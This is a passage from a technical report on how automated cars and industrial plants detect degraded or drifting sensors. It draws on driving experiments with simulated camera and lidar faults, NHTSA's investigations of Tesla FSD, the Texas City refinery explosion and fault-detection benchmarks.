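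The team applied 72 kinds of artificial degradation to recorded sensor data and measured how the systems' outputs changed. Of these, 56 ran fast enough for live driving, and the team added them to the car's sensor data during 119 drives along a public street at 20 km/h. Each test started at the highest severity, and the team lowered it only if the car failed, for instance by swerving off course or hitting a parked car.

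The car failed at one or more severities with 15 of the 36 camera degradations and 16 of the 20 lidar degradations. The share of objects the detector lost was a poor predictor of which degradations made the car fail. With lidar points randomly removed, the detector lost 26% of the objects it had found in the original recording, yet the car completed its route at the highest severity. With scattered noise, the detector lost less than 4% of the objects, but the car failed at all three severities.

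The camera system showed the same mismatch. Artificial raindrops changed the steering command by roughly 50 degrees of steering-wheel angle in the recorded data, but the car still finished its route with the raindrops applied. A filter that removed broad areas of light and shade changed the command by only about 18 degrees, but at the highest severity the car hit an obstacle near the end of the route.

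Steering error in the recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, where 1 would mean that the degradations had the same order on both measures. For lost lidar detections, the correlation was 0.40. None of the five camera tests with the largest steering errors in the recordings were among the five with the highest failure rates on the road.

The timing of missed detections may explain part of the mismatch. During the lidar drives, parked cars sometimes vanished from the obstacle list for a few frames and then reappeared. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path. An average over the whole drive does not show such gaps. A detector that misses 6% of the frames in an 80-second drive misses about five seconds in total. The misses may do no harm if they are spread out one frame at a time. But at 20 km/h the car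 travels 5.6 meters in a second, so a one-second gap next to a parked car can be enough to cause a collision.

The team ran 119 drives across 56 degradations at several severities, so most settings got about one drive and some individual results could be due to chance. The weak correlations rest on many settings and are more reliable than any single comparison. The team also trained the camera network on the same street they used for testing.

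### Why a threshold on detector quality can be too strict and too lax

Lambertenghi and colleagues used recorded data to measure the average share of its usual detections that the lidar detector lost under each degradation. Based on these averages, an alarm set to go off when the loss exceeds 10% would miss 7 of the 16 degradations that made the car fail. It would also go off for one of the four that the car handled.

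Lowering the threshold to 3% would catch all 16 harmful degradations but also raise an alarm for two of the four harmless ones. This apparent benefit depends on choosing the threshold after seeing the results. The mildest harmful degradation made the detector lose 3.0% of its detections, and a harmless one made it lose 2.7%. A car in traffic could hardly measure such a small difference without a clean scan for comparison.

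For the camera system, a steering-error threshold low enough to catch every harmful degradation would also raise an alarm for more than half of the 21 degradations that the car handled.

The production cars also had both problems. Vehicle 3 reported a sensor error while its braking still worked, and Vehicle 1 took about 15 minutes to report one. Measuring a camera-health score's lead time up to the point where the detector fails, as Aher did, has a related problem, because the car may become unsafe before or after that point.

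An alarm could instead use a signal closer to the driving decision, such as how often tracked objects vanish and reappear, or how sharply the steering command changes between frames. Neither is enough on its own. With artificial glass-like blur, for example, the camera system steered fairly smoothly along a path well off course.

### Whether fusion also hides a failing sensor

Combining sensors helps in some cases. In real traffic, adding the camera to the lidar on the VALISENS cars raised average precision for pedestrians from 56% to 65%, although the tracking score for pedestrians fell. Combining sensors probably also explains why Apollo tolerates mist and dust on the camera.

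Strong light can remove this benefit by overexposing a camera and blinding a lidar at the same time. Tian and colleagues found that violations became much more frequent when both sensors were affected. A car that relies on cameras alone has no other type of sensor to use when they are impaired, a concern also relevant to crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. They don't measure how often this happens, but an example shows why it could matter. Suppose a camera and a radar each independently miss a stopped car once in 100 encounters, and the system brakes if either one detects the car. The system will fail to brake once in 10,000 encounters, but if the radar silently fails, that rate rises to once in 100. The driver would probably notice nothing, since the car still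 brakes 99% of the time.

Vehicle 2 in the Virginia Tech study may be an example of silent degradation. It passed all 15 tests with degraded radar and never displayed a warning. Either its radar worked despite the treatments or its camera compensated for them. If the camera compensated, the car was relying on a single sensor with no warning to the driver. The team always left the camera clear in these tests, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

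A separate fault detector can keep sensor fusion from masking a camera fault. Wan and colleagues use a network that checks the raw camera images for faults and can report them to the fusion software. It classified about 97% of test images correctly. A car that receives such a report can request cleaning or switch to a reduced driving mode while its other sensors still work.

### The limits of simulated dirt, fog and glare

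Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested their camera system in real conditions: mud on the windshield, raindrops, low sun and a wet road. It failed in 11 of 12 drives, including all three with raindrops, although it had finished its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity. The routes differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but passing a simulated test doesn't guarantee that a system can handle the real condition.

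Simulated degradation was more useful for training. The network completed all 12 drives in bad real-world conditions after the team retrained it on a mix of clean and artificially degraded images. The artificial effects didn't need to look realistic.

Computing time limits realism in live tests. The car's lidar delivers a scan every 0.2 seconds, but two detailed models of snowfall took 22 and 36 seconds to process one scan. For the drives, the team used a simpler model in which a lidar point at distance *d* survives with probability

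*P*(*d*) = e^(−*αd*)

where *α* sets the severity. With *α* = 0.02 per meter, 82% of points survive at 10 meters and 37% at 50 meters. In tests on recorded data, the simple version of fog left 77% of the original detections, compared with 88% and 95% for two more detailed versions. The "same" fog can therefore be mild or severe depending on the software.

Physical imitations of sensor faults have similar problems. The Virginia Tech team graded shellac by the number of coats, but on Vehicle 3 the heaviest coating caused fewer lane-detection errors than the lighter ones, possibly because it had fewer air bubbles.

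Tian and colleagues recreated some of their simulated violations with a real Apollo car, using paper and confetti on the camera lens and cardboard boxes as other road users. About 60% of the violations from camera faults recurred, as did about 80% of those from a tilted or displaced lidar. In the other 40% or so of camera cases, either the simulator was wrong or the physical setup differed too much from the simulation.

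All of these experiments also applied the degradation at a fixed level instead of letting it build up. They can show whether a car copes with a given amount of mud, but not how many days it would drive with a slowly worsening lens before an alarm went off.

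## Crash investigations: Tesla's detection of degraded camera vision

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) shows how a camera-based system can fail in real glare, fog and dust. FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. On October 17, 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD (PE24031) after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars.

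According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis is NHTSA's last step before it either closes a case or pushes for a recall, and the agency typically completes one within 18 months. An investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

### The nine crashes

By the end of the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The fatal crash, on November 28, 2023, killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in these crashes FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes when it reviewed Tesla's responses. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

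If NHTSA's account is right, the camera degradation in these crashes fell in the undetected range. Drivers can usually see fog and glare, unlike slow sensor drift, but they can't tell whether the software still tracks the car ahead. Some camera problems give the driver no sign. Electrek reports that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, and that the system sometimes fails to detect it.

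Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the number of miles people drove with FSD in glare, fog or dust. Comparing that rate with the rate for people driving without FSD would require their mileage in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward, but those figures would not separate clear from poor visibility, and they begin after the fatal crash.

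The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The crashes most relevant to this report, in which the system didn't detect poor visibility, are probably also the hardest to find, because the car's records would contain no visibility alert. NHTSA is analyzing six more recent incidents that may be related.

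### The degradation detection system

In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed a degradation detection system, which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to recognize when conditions impair the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA has not publicly described how Tesla's detection system works. It later requested training data, a confidence value and a cutoff, which suggests that the system is a trained classifier that scores how degraded the camera's view is and triggers an alert when the score crosses a fault threshold.

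Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA gives both dates but does not say that the report prompted the update. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. The update would apparently not have affected the other six.

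NHTSA does not explain why the update would have made no difference in those six. If the view deteriorated within a second or two, as when a car turns into low sun, even a sensitive detector would leave the driver little time. If the detector didn't recognize the condition, more training examples or a different cutoff might help.

When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the agency's concern to both the original and updated systems.

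### What an outsider needs to judge the threshold

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due on August 12 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The requests cover most of what an outsider would need to judge any alarm of this kind, so they are useful beyond this case. On August 6, the agency extended eight of the deadlines to September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The table lists the requests that bear most directly on the threshold.

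| Information requested | What it would help to show | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence threshold that triggers each alert | Where the fault threshold lies | September 23 |
| Counts of true and false positives and negatives, with the cutoff | The false alarm rate and the share of missed detections | August 12 |
| Time from an obscured view to its recognition, and from there to an alert | The detection delay | August 12 |
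| Conditions that the system cannot recognize | Known gaps in its coverage | August 12 |
| Changes since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with any trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms led to more missed detections | September 23 |
| Reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024, with any safety studies | Whether drivers still notice the alert | August 12 |
| Alerts before each crash, and the time from the last one to the crash | Whether the driver had time to act | September 23 |

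The threshold is hard to interpret without the counts of true and false positives and negatives. Suppose Tesla tested a classifier on 1,000 video clips with glare, fog or dust and 100,000 clear ones, and the classifier flagged 900 of the degraded clips and 1,000 of the clear ones. It would miss 10% of the degraded clips and raise a false alarm on 1% of the clear ones. Its overall accuracy would be 98.9%, but a classifier that never raised an alert would score 99.0%, so a manufacturer that published only accuracy could make a useless alarm look effective.

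The four counts can be misleading if they ignore timing. An alert half a second before a crash may count as a true positive because the classifier recognized the fog, but at 60 mph the car travels only about 13 meters in that time. NHTSA therefore also asked how much time passes between the view becoming obscured, the system recognizing it, the alert, and FSD disengaging.

The counts also depend on the labels in the test data. If nobody has labeled a dusty road as degraded, the system's failure to raise an alert there counts as a true negative. The labeling limitations Tesla described concerned crash records, so they don't show that the test data have this problem. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test sets contain. It also requested ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the alert.

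NHTSA also asked whether Tesla adjusted the alarm's cutoffs because of "direct photon counting", a camera improvement that Tesla says removes the effects of glare. Raising fewer glare alerts is reasonable if the cameras can now see through glare. But if the improvement works less well than Tesla believes, relaxing the cutoffs would let a wider range of degradation go undetected.

A driver can also miss an alert that appears in time. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, even though the car's records would show the alert. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognize the need to intervene. A quieter alert might be justified if most of the alerts were false, but showing that would require counts of true and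 false alerts.

Drivers' expectations of FSD also affect how closely they watch the road. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video that describes FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this statement has less reason to take over in fog when no alert appears.

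Both deadlines had passed by early December 2026, with no sign of a published reply from Tesla, a recall or a decision to close the case. Tesla may have replied privately, since manufacturers can request confidential treatment for business information. If NHTSA keeps to its typical 18 months, it will finish the engineering analysis around September 2027.

### The cost of false braking

An earlier investigation, PE22002, concerned the opposite error, in which Teslas braked for no apparent reason. NHTSA opened it on February 16, 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022) describes drivers' reports of sudden braking at highway speeds, often several times in one drive. Many drivers called it "phantom braking".

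NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation, is dated June 29, 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on July 2. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, roughly one for every 27 cars, and identified no collisions.

Typically, a car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph in three seconds feels like ordinary braking, but losing 20 mph in one second is close to as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that could explain the braking, and many described sunny weather with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override it.

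In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates that targeted the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain much of this decline, but some of it may reflect fading attention, because complaints had also risen around public events such as a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

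The contrast between 25,900 incidents without a crash and nine crashes shows how differently the two errors come to light, but it is little help in judging which is more dangerous. A driver notices false braking at once and can complain the same day. When the system fails to recognize glare, the driver may notice nothing unless there is a crash. A manufacturer that adjusts its software in response to complaints will therefore hear much more about false positives than about missed detections. This could lead it to make a system less sensitive than it should be, though NHTSA's documents don't show that Tesla did so.

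They also do not show that fixing the false braking caused the later crashes. One investigation concerns cars braking for obstacles that aren't there, and the other concerns a failure to warn that glare is affecting the camera's view of the road. Changing the cutoff for one error need not affect the other. The two could interact if FSD slows down whenever it classifies visibility as poor, because making it less likely to slow down might also make it slower to recognize real fog.

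In its request about false braking in poor visibility, NHTSA addresses this possibility and asks specifically for changes in the rates of true positives and false negatives. The request covers only updates from April 2023 onward, so it excludes the two from early 2022. A separate request for all changes that may relate to the alleged defect could still include them.

Tesla's move to cameras alone is relevant to both investigations. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data on false braking "aligned with" the change in mid-2021, but it did not conclude that the change caused the braking. Complaints began to climb in November 2021, some months later, and other parts of the software may have changed in the meantime.

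### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla's main argument for using only cameras is that a second sensor can make the system worse. When radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose between them. If it acts on a false radar echo, the car brakes unnecessarily. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Musk wrote publicly that radar had begun to lower the signal-to-noise ratio as vision improved. He added that humans drive with their eyes and biological neural networks. Cost also matters, since The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) notes that a successful camera-only system could give Tesla a significant advantage over rivals such as Waymo, which also uses lidar.

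Musk's position is less absolute than his public statement suggests. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an article strongly critical of Tesla, quotes private messages in which he agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek disputes this and notes that high-resolution radar is now widely available. It also cites reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

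A simple calculation shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose that in clear weather a camera estimates the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 meter, and a radar's typical error is 3 meters. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the camera 90% of the weight and has an error of 0.95 meters. Adding the radar therefore reduces the error by only 5 centimeters, and a few false echoes could easily cancel that benefit.

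If glare raises the camera's error to 10 meters, the best weighted average gives the camera only 8% of the weight and has an error of 2.9 meters. If the system doesn't recognize the glare and keeps the old weights, the error is 9 meters, so the radar hardly helps. The system therefore still needs to detect degraded vision, though radar makes this easier because a large, persistent disagreement between the two sensors suggests that one of them has a problem.

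A person who drives into dense fog usually recognizes that visibility is poor and slows down. A camera-only car similarly needs to detect when its cameras can't see well, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system can do this.

Tesla's internal document "Radar Saves Us" may show what the company knew about these limits. Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation, and the agency has asked for the related messages, test records and safety assessments. NHTSA considers the document relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system and to changes in the degradation detection system. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek infers from the title that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss.

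Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that direct photon counting eliminates the effects of glare. Even if it does, it may not help much in fog or dust, which can scatter or block the light from a car ahead before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars and software versions have the feature, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

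## Industrial plants: drifting sensors and slowly developing faults

A thermometer inside a chemical reactor may run for months before a technician can reach it, whereas a driver can wipe a camera lens between trips. Plants also use many of their sensors to adjust the process. When a controller sets a valve according to a temperature reading, an error in the reading changes the actual temperature.

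### Sensor faults that still produce believable numbers

A sensor with a partial fault keeps sending readings that look reasonable, so the fault is harder to notice than a complete loss of signal. Engineers usually distinguish five kinds of partial fault. In the table, *T* is the true value, *t* is the time since the fault began, and *b*, *r* and *g* are constants.

| Fault | Reading | Visible sign |
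|---|---|---|
| Bias | *T* + *b* | A jump when the fault begins |
| Drift | *T* + *rt* | None at first |
| Scaling | *g* × *T* | An error that grows with the measured value |
| Added noise | *T* + random error | More scatter than usual |
| Freezing | The last value before the fault | No scatter at all |

Drift is the hardest to detect because it begins without a jump, leaves the scatter unchanged and stays within the normal range for a long time. Plants themselves also change slowly, as catalysts lose activity, deposits build up in heat exchangers and cooling water gets warmer in summer. A monitor that adapts to these changes can also adapt to the drift, like the moving baselines described earlier.

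In a simulation from *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025), one of three related variables drifted by 0.01 per sample for 300 samples. The monitors flagged between 63% and 86% of those samples at a false alarm rate of about 1%. If all the misses came at the start, the best monitor detected the drift only when it reached about 0.4 and the worst only at 1.1, roughly 4 and 11 times the standard deviation of the noise. The detection rate also depends on the length of the recording, since with the same delay and 3,000 drifting samples, the best monitor would have flagged about 99% of them.

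### Soft sensors

Some quantities take too long or cost too much to measure continuously. The standard test case in this field is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant based on a real one and published in 1993. According to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026), the plant's product analyzer takes a sample every 15 minutes and needs another 15 minutes to deliver the result, so the newest figure is always between 15 and 30 minutes old.

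A soft sensor is a model that uses fast, cheap measurements, such as temperatures and flows, to estimate a quantity that is slow to measure. Engineers fit it to past laboratory results, and its estimates can go wrong when the plant moves away from the conditions those results cover.

In a distillation column that separates two liquids, the boiling temperature at a fixed pressure depends on the mixture's composition. A soft sensor can therefore learn to estimate impurity from temperature, for example that 80 °C means 1% impurity and each extra degree adds half a percentage point. If the pressure rises and the same mixture now boils at 82 °C, the soft sensor's estimate is 2% although the true figure is still 1%. A controller that acts on this estimate wastes energy purifying a product that is already pure enough. If the pressure falls, the estimate is too low, and impure product can leave the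 plant.

Adding pressure as an input helps only if the pressure varied enough in the training data, but a well-run plant keeps it nearly constant. Changing the product mix can cause the same problem. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a version of the Tennessee Eastman plant that can switch from an equal split of its two products to a 90/10 split, which changes the flows, pressures and temperatures together. Each value may stay in a familiar range while the combination is new, in which case range checks on single sensors would not trigger.

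Laboratory results eventually expose the error, and operators often shift the estimate to match the latest result. This corrects a constant error, but it can also hide a drifting input sensor, because each correction offsets a little more of the drift and nobody has a reason to look for its cause.

### How feedback control hides a drifting sensor

A feedback controller compares a reading with a set point and adjusts a valve or heater until the two match. If the reading is wrong, the controller makes it match by moving the real process away from the set point.

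Suppose a heated reactor has a set point of 180 °C, and its thermometer begins to read low by an additional 0.1 °C each week. The controller adds heat whenever the reading falls below 180, so after *w* weeks:

reading = true temperature − 0.1*w* = 180

true temperature = 180 + 0.1*w*

Suppose also that the room is at 20 °C, that heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference between the reactor and the room, and that the rate of an unwanted side reaction doubles with every 10 °C rise.

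| Week | Reading | True temperature | Heater output | Side reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 °C | 180 °C | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 180 °C | 181 °C | 100.6% | 107% |
| 20 | 180 °C | 182 °C | 101.3% | 115% |
| 40 | 180 °C | 184 °C | 102.5% | 132% |

After 40 weeks, the side reaction runs about a third faster, but the temperature chart still shows a flat line at 180 °C, so no alarm threshold on this reading can catch the drift. Without the controller, the reading would have fallen to 176 °C, and a low-temperature alarm at 177 °C would have gone off after 30 weeks. Good control therefore hides the drift from operators by keeping it out of the signal they are most likely to watch.

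The 2.5% rise in heater output is still some evidence of the drift. But output also rises by about 6% if the room cools from 20 °C to 10 °C in winter, so the monitor would have to correct for room temperature to distinguish the drift.

A second thermometer outside the control loop would show the true temperature. If each instrument has random noise of 0.5 °C, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C. The drift would exceed three standard deviations after 21 weeks in a single comparison, or after just over two weeks in the average of 100 independent comparisons.

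### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report, operators restarting a unit pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the accident, the liquid stood at about 158 feet, but the level instrument showed about 8 feet, and its reading had been slowly falling.

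The instrument covered only the bottom few feet of the tower and measured the upward push of the liquid on a submerged body. Once the liquid covered that body completely, adding more did not change the push. Heating made the liquid less dense, which reduced the push. The reading therefore fell as the tower warmed up, as if the level were returning to normal.

The failure was only partly silent. One high-level alarm had sounded during the night, but operators were used to running above that level during startups. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. No learned model was involved, but a model fed by the same sensor would have received the same false value, which was plausible enough to pass a range check.

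The flow meters could have revealed the error, since a tower that takes in liquid for hours and releases none must be filling up. The Board criticized the control room display for not making this imbalance clear.

### Hotelling's T-squared and squared prediction error

Plants with many sensors often automate such cross-checks with two statistics. Both usually start from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which healthy readings tend to vary together and keeps the most important ones. Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, describe the two as complementary. Apart from constant factors, they are:

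*T*² = Σ *t*ₐ² / *λ*ₐ

SPE = Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

Here *t*ₐ is the position of the current readings along direction *a*, and *λ*ₐ is the usual variance in that direction. Hotelling's T-squared is large when the plant is far from its normal state along the kept directions. In the squared prediction error (SPE), *x*ⱼ is the reading of sensor *j* and *x̂*ⱼ is its value reconstructed from the kept directions. SPE is large when the readings depart from the usual relationships between sensors.

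Suppose two thermometers on the same vessel have a correlation of 0.9, and their readings are expressed in standard deviations from their means. PCA keeps the direction in which both rise together, which has a variance of 1.9. The leftover direction, in which one rises and the other falls, has a variance of 0.1. If both thermometers read 2, T-squared is 4.2, below its 99% limit of 6.6, and SPE is zero. If one reads 1 and the other −1, T-squared is zero, but SPE is 2, three times its limit of 0.66. An alarm on either thermometer alone would miss this disagreement, because each reading is only one standard deviation from its mean.

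These statistics can catch a drifting sensor when another sensor measures something closely related. In the reactor example with one thermometer, the drift shows up only in the heater output, and the change there may be too small to cross either limit.

### Why three Tennessee Eastman faults escape

The Tennessee Eastman simulator records 52 variables every three minutes, including 11 valve positions and other control outputs. In the usual test, a fault begins 8 hours into a 48-hour run. Modern detectors easily catch most faults, but three are commonly considered undetectable. Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of one feed stream, fault 9 is random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water.

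*Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) excludes these faults, citing earlier findings that they cause no observable change in the mean, variance or higher-order statistics of the data. Duma and colleagues found that ordinary PCA charts did no better than guessing on fault 3, no matter how many principal components the charts used.

Feedback control is the main reason. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) calls the three faults "controllable" because the control system compensates for them well enough to keep the process in its normal state. It argues that a good detector should therefore not raise an alarm for them, since operators would see the alarm as false and lose trust in the system.

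This is a reasonable argument for fault 3, where the sensors are accurate and the controller keeps the plant on target. It is weaker for fault 15, because a maintenance team may want to know about a sticking valve before it jams. It fails for a drifting control sensor, where the same steady readings would mean that the controller is pushing the plant off target. None of the benchmark's described faults is a sensor fault. Its one slow drift, fault 13, is a real change in the speed of the reactions, and most detectors find it. Good results on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a detector can find sensor drift.

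The simulator also includes faults that leave a lasting trace even though the controller compensates for them. After fault 5, a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, the process measurements return to normal but some control outputs stay shifted. In the 2019 study, PCA with 12 directions flagged only 33% of the samples after this fault, while a recurrent neural network and PCA with all 52 directions both flagged all of them. The 12-direction version therefore missed samples because it had discarded the relevant direction.

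### What learned detectors achieve

The table gives the percentage of faulty samples flagged, with the false alarm rate in parentheses. The 2019 study measured false alarm rates on separate healthy data, while *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (Zhang, 2026) measured them on the healthy hours before each fault.

| Detector | Fault 3 | Fault 9 | Fault 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 12 directions (2019) | 7.0 (5.0) | 7.9 (5.0) | 10.6 (5.0) |
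| PCA, all 52 directions (2019) | 19.8 (4.9) | 15.3 (4.9) | 26.9 (4.9) |
| Recurrent neural network (2019) | 5.0 (4.8) | 5.0 (4.8) | 7.1 (4.8) |
| Plain autoencoder (Zhang) | 6.5 (4.4) | 7.9 (6.9) | 9.1 (3.8) |
| Causal graph autoencoder (Zhang) | 17.9 (12.9) | 16.8 (5.1) | 21.9 (4.5) |

An autoencoder, a reconstruction method, learns to compress and rebuild healthy readings. Zhang's version also learns which variables influence which others. It had the highest detection rate on all three faults among the eight learned detectors Zhang compared, but on fault 3 it flagged healthy samples almost as often as faulty ones.

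The old method in the second row did about as well on these faults as the best new one, but its results may be overstated. The 2019 study found that this model already treated several variables as abnormal before fault 3 began, so its true false alarm rate in those runs may have been higher than 4.9%.

An alarm that fires on 17% of samples during fault 9 and 5% of healthy samples would still be useful over time. At 480 samples a day, it would fire about 80 times on a day with the fault and about 24 times on a healthy day. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that PCA combined with CUSUM, which adds up such small differences, can find these faults, but only a relatively long time after they begin. Calling these faults undetectable therefore mostly means that they can't be detected from one sample at a tolerable false alarm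 rate.

The false alarm rate in service can also exceed the rate an engineer chose. Zhang set the limits of both statistics for a nominal rate of 1%, but the causal graph autoencoder's rate averaged 5.9% across the test runs.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested a graph neural network trained only on healthy runs. Its AUROC was 0.50 on fault 3, 0.54 on fault 9 and 0.52 on fault 15, where 0.5 is chance. It also scored only 0.52 on fault 4, a step in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water that other detectors find almost every time. One likely cause is that the researchers subtracted each window's own average from the data before giving it to the network. After this subtraction, a valve that moves to a new position and stays there looks normal. The results fit this explanation, since six of the seven step faults scored 0.70 or less, while every random-variation fault except fault 9 scored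 at least 0.88.

*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compares simpler detectors but leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15. These are the hardest faults to detect, so an average that excludes them makes a detector look more sensitive than it is. The choice of method still matters a great deal for the remaining faults. With every alarm set at three standard deviations above the mean healthy error, accuracy on fault 5 ranged from 16% for a form of PCA to nearly 100% for a set of linear regressions, each of which predicted one variable from all the others.

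Duma and colleagues report detecting faults 3 and 9 after tuning their model to separate healthy data from examples of faulty data. This shows that the data contain some trace of these faults. But a plant rarely has labeled recordings of a fault that nobody has noticed, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what an engineer could expect in practice.

### Monitoring what the controller does

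If a controller keeps the measured value steady, a monitor can instead check whether the controller's actions still have their usual effect. *LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) trains a model on recordings of healthy operation to predict how each control output affects later sensor readings. It then re-estimates these effects from recent data and raises an alarm when they have changed by more than healthy variation can explain.

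In Tennessee Eastman fault 7, a feed line loses pressure and the controller compensates by changing a valve command. The method identified the affected valve in 248 of 249 evaluations, which came from 83 separate runs and three trained models. It raised a false alarm in 9 of 249 healthy evaluations (3.6%), below its target of 5%. That target applies to a whole recording, so it is much stricter than the rates in the table above. A detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of samples would raise about 48 in a 48-hour recording.

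This reliability takes time, because each estimate uses 19.2 hours of data. The method also responds only to changes in equipment, not to errors in sensors. In a separate simulation with two pumps and three tank-level sensors, it raised an alarm in only 1 of 30 recordings with a constant offset in a level sensor, the same rate as for healthy recordings. A simple linear prediction model detected all 30 offsets but also raised alarms on 5 of the 30 healthy recordings. Detecting both worn valves and drifting sensors would therefore require more than one kind of monitor.

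### Missing sensors and noisy sensors

A model can also be built to tolerate sensor faults without detecting them. Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested whether models that tolerate missing sensors also tolerate noisy ones. About two thirds of the examples came from vibration sensors on industrial machinery, and the rest came from earthquake sensors and an optical fiber in a borehole. The task was to decide whether each eight-channel example contained an event, such as a small earthquake or a machine fault.

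During training, Kurosawa set each channel to zero with 20% probability so that the networks would not rely on any single sensor. The table shows the AUROC of three of these networks.

| Network | All sensors healthy | 4 of 8 sensors missing | Heavy noise on all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.572 |
| Temporal convolutional | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.532 |
| CEPHALON | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.939 |

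The noise had about 1.8 times the power of the signal. The two simple networks lost almost no accuracy when half their sensors disappeared, but fell nearly to chance under noise. CEPHALON, a larger network that Kurosawa designed, performed well in both cases. An engineer who tests only for missing sensors could therefore badly overestimate how well a model works with degraded ones.

Kurosawa attributes most of CEPHALON's noise tolerance to its training method. Without that method, the network's AUROC at a still higher noise level fell from 0.899 to 0.603, whereas switching off most of its duplicate parts lowered it only to 0.853. But the simple networks had the same training and still collapsed, so the training must work with something else in CEPHALON's design.

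A drifting sensor sends a clean, consistent signal that is wrong, and neither test reproduces this. One test replaces a channel with zeros, which a network can learn to ignore, and the other adds random noise, which partly averages out.

Other methods assume that the failed sensors have already been identified. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) studies road traffic forecasts that combine data from many roadside detectors. On one network, combining the detectors reduced the forecast error by 42.9% compared with treating each detector separately. When half the detectors failed and their readings were replaced with average values, the combined forecast was 7.4% worse than the separate ones, even for locations whose own detectors still worked. The paper's method fills in a failed detector's internal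 representation from those of the working detectors, which kept the error reduction at 42.0%.

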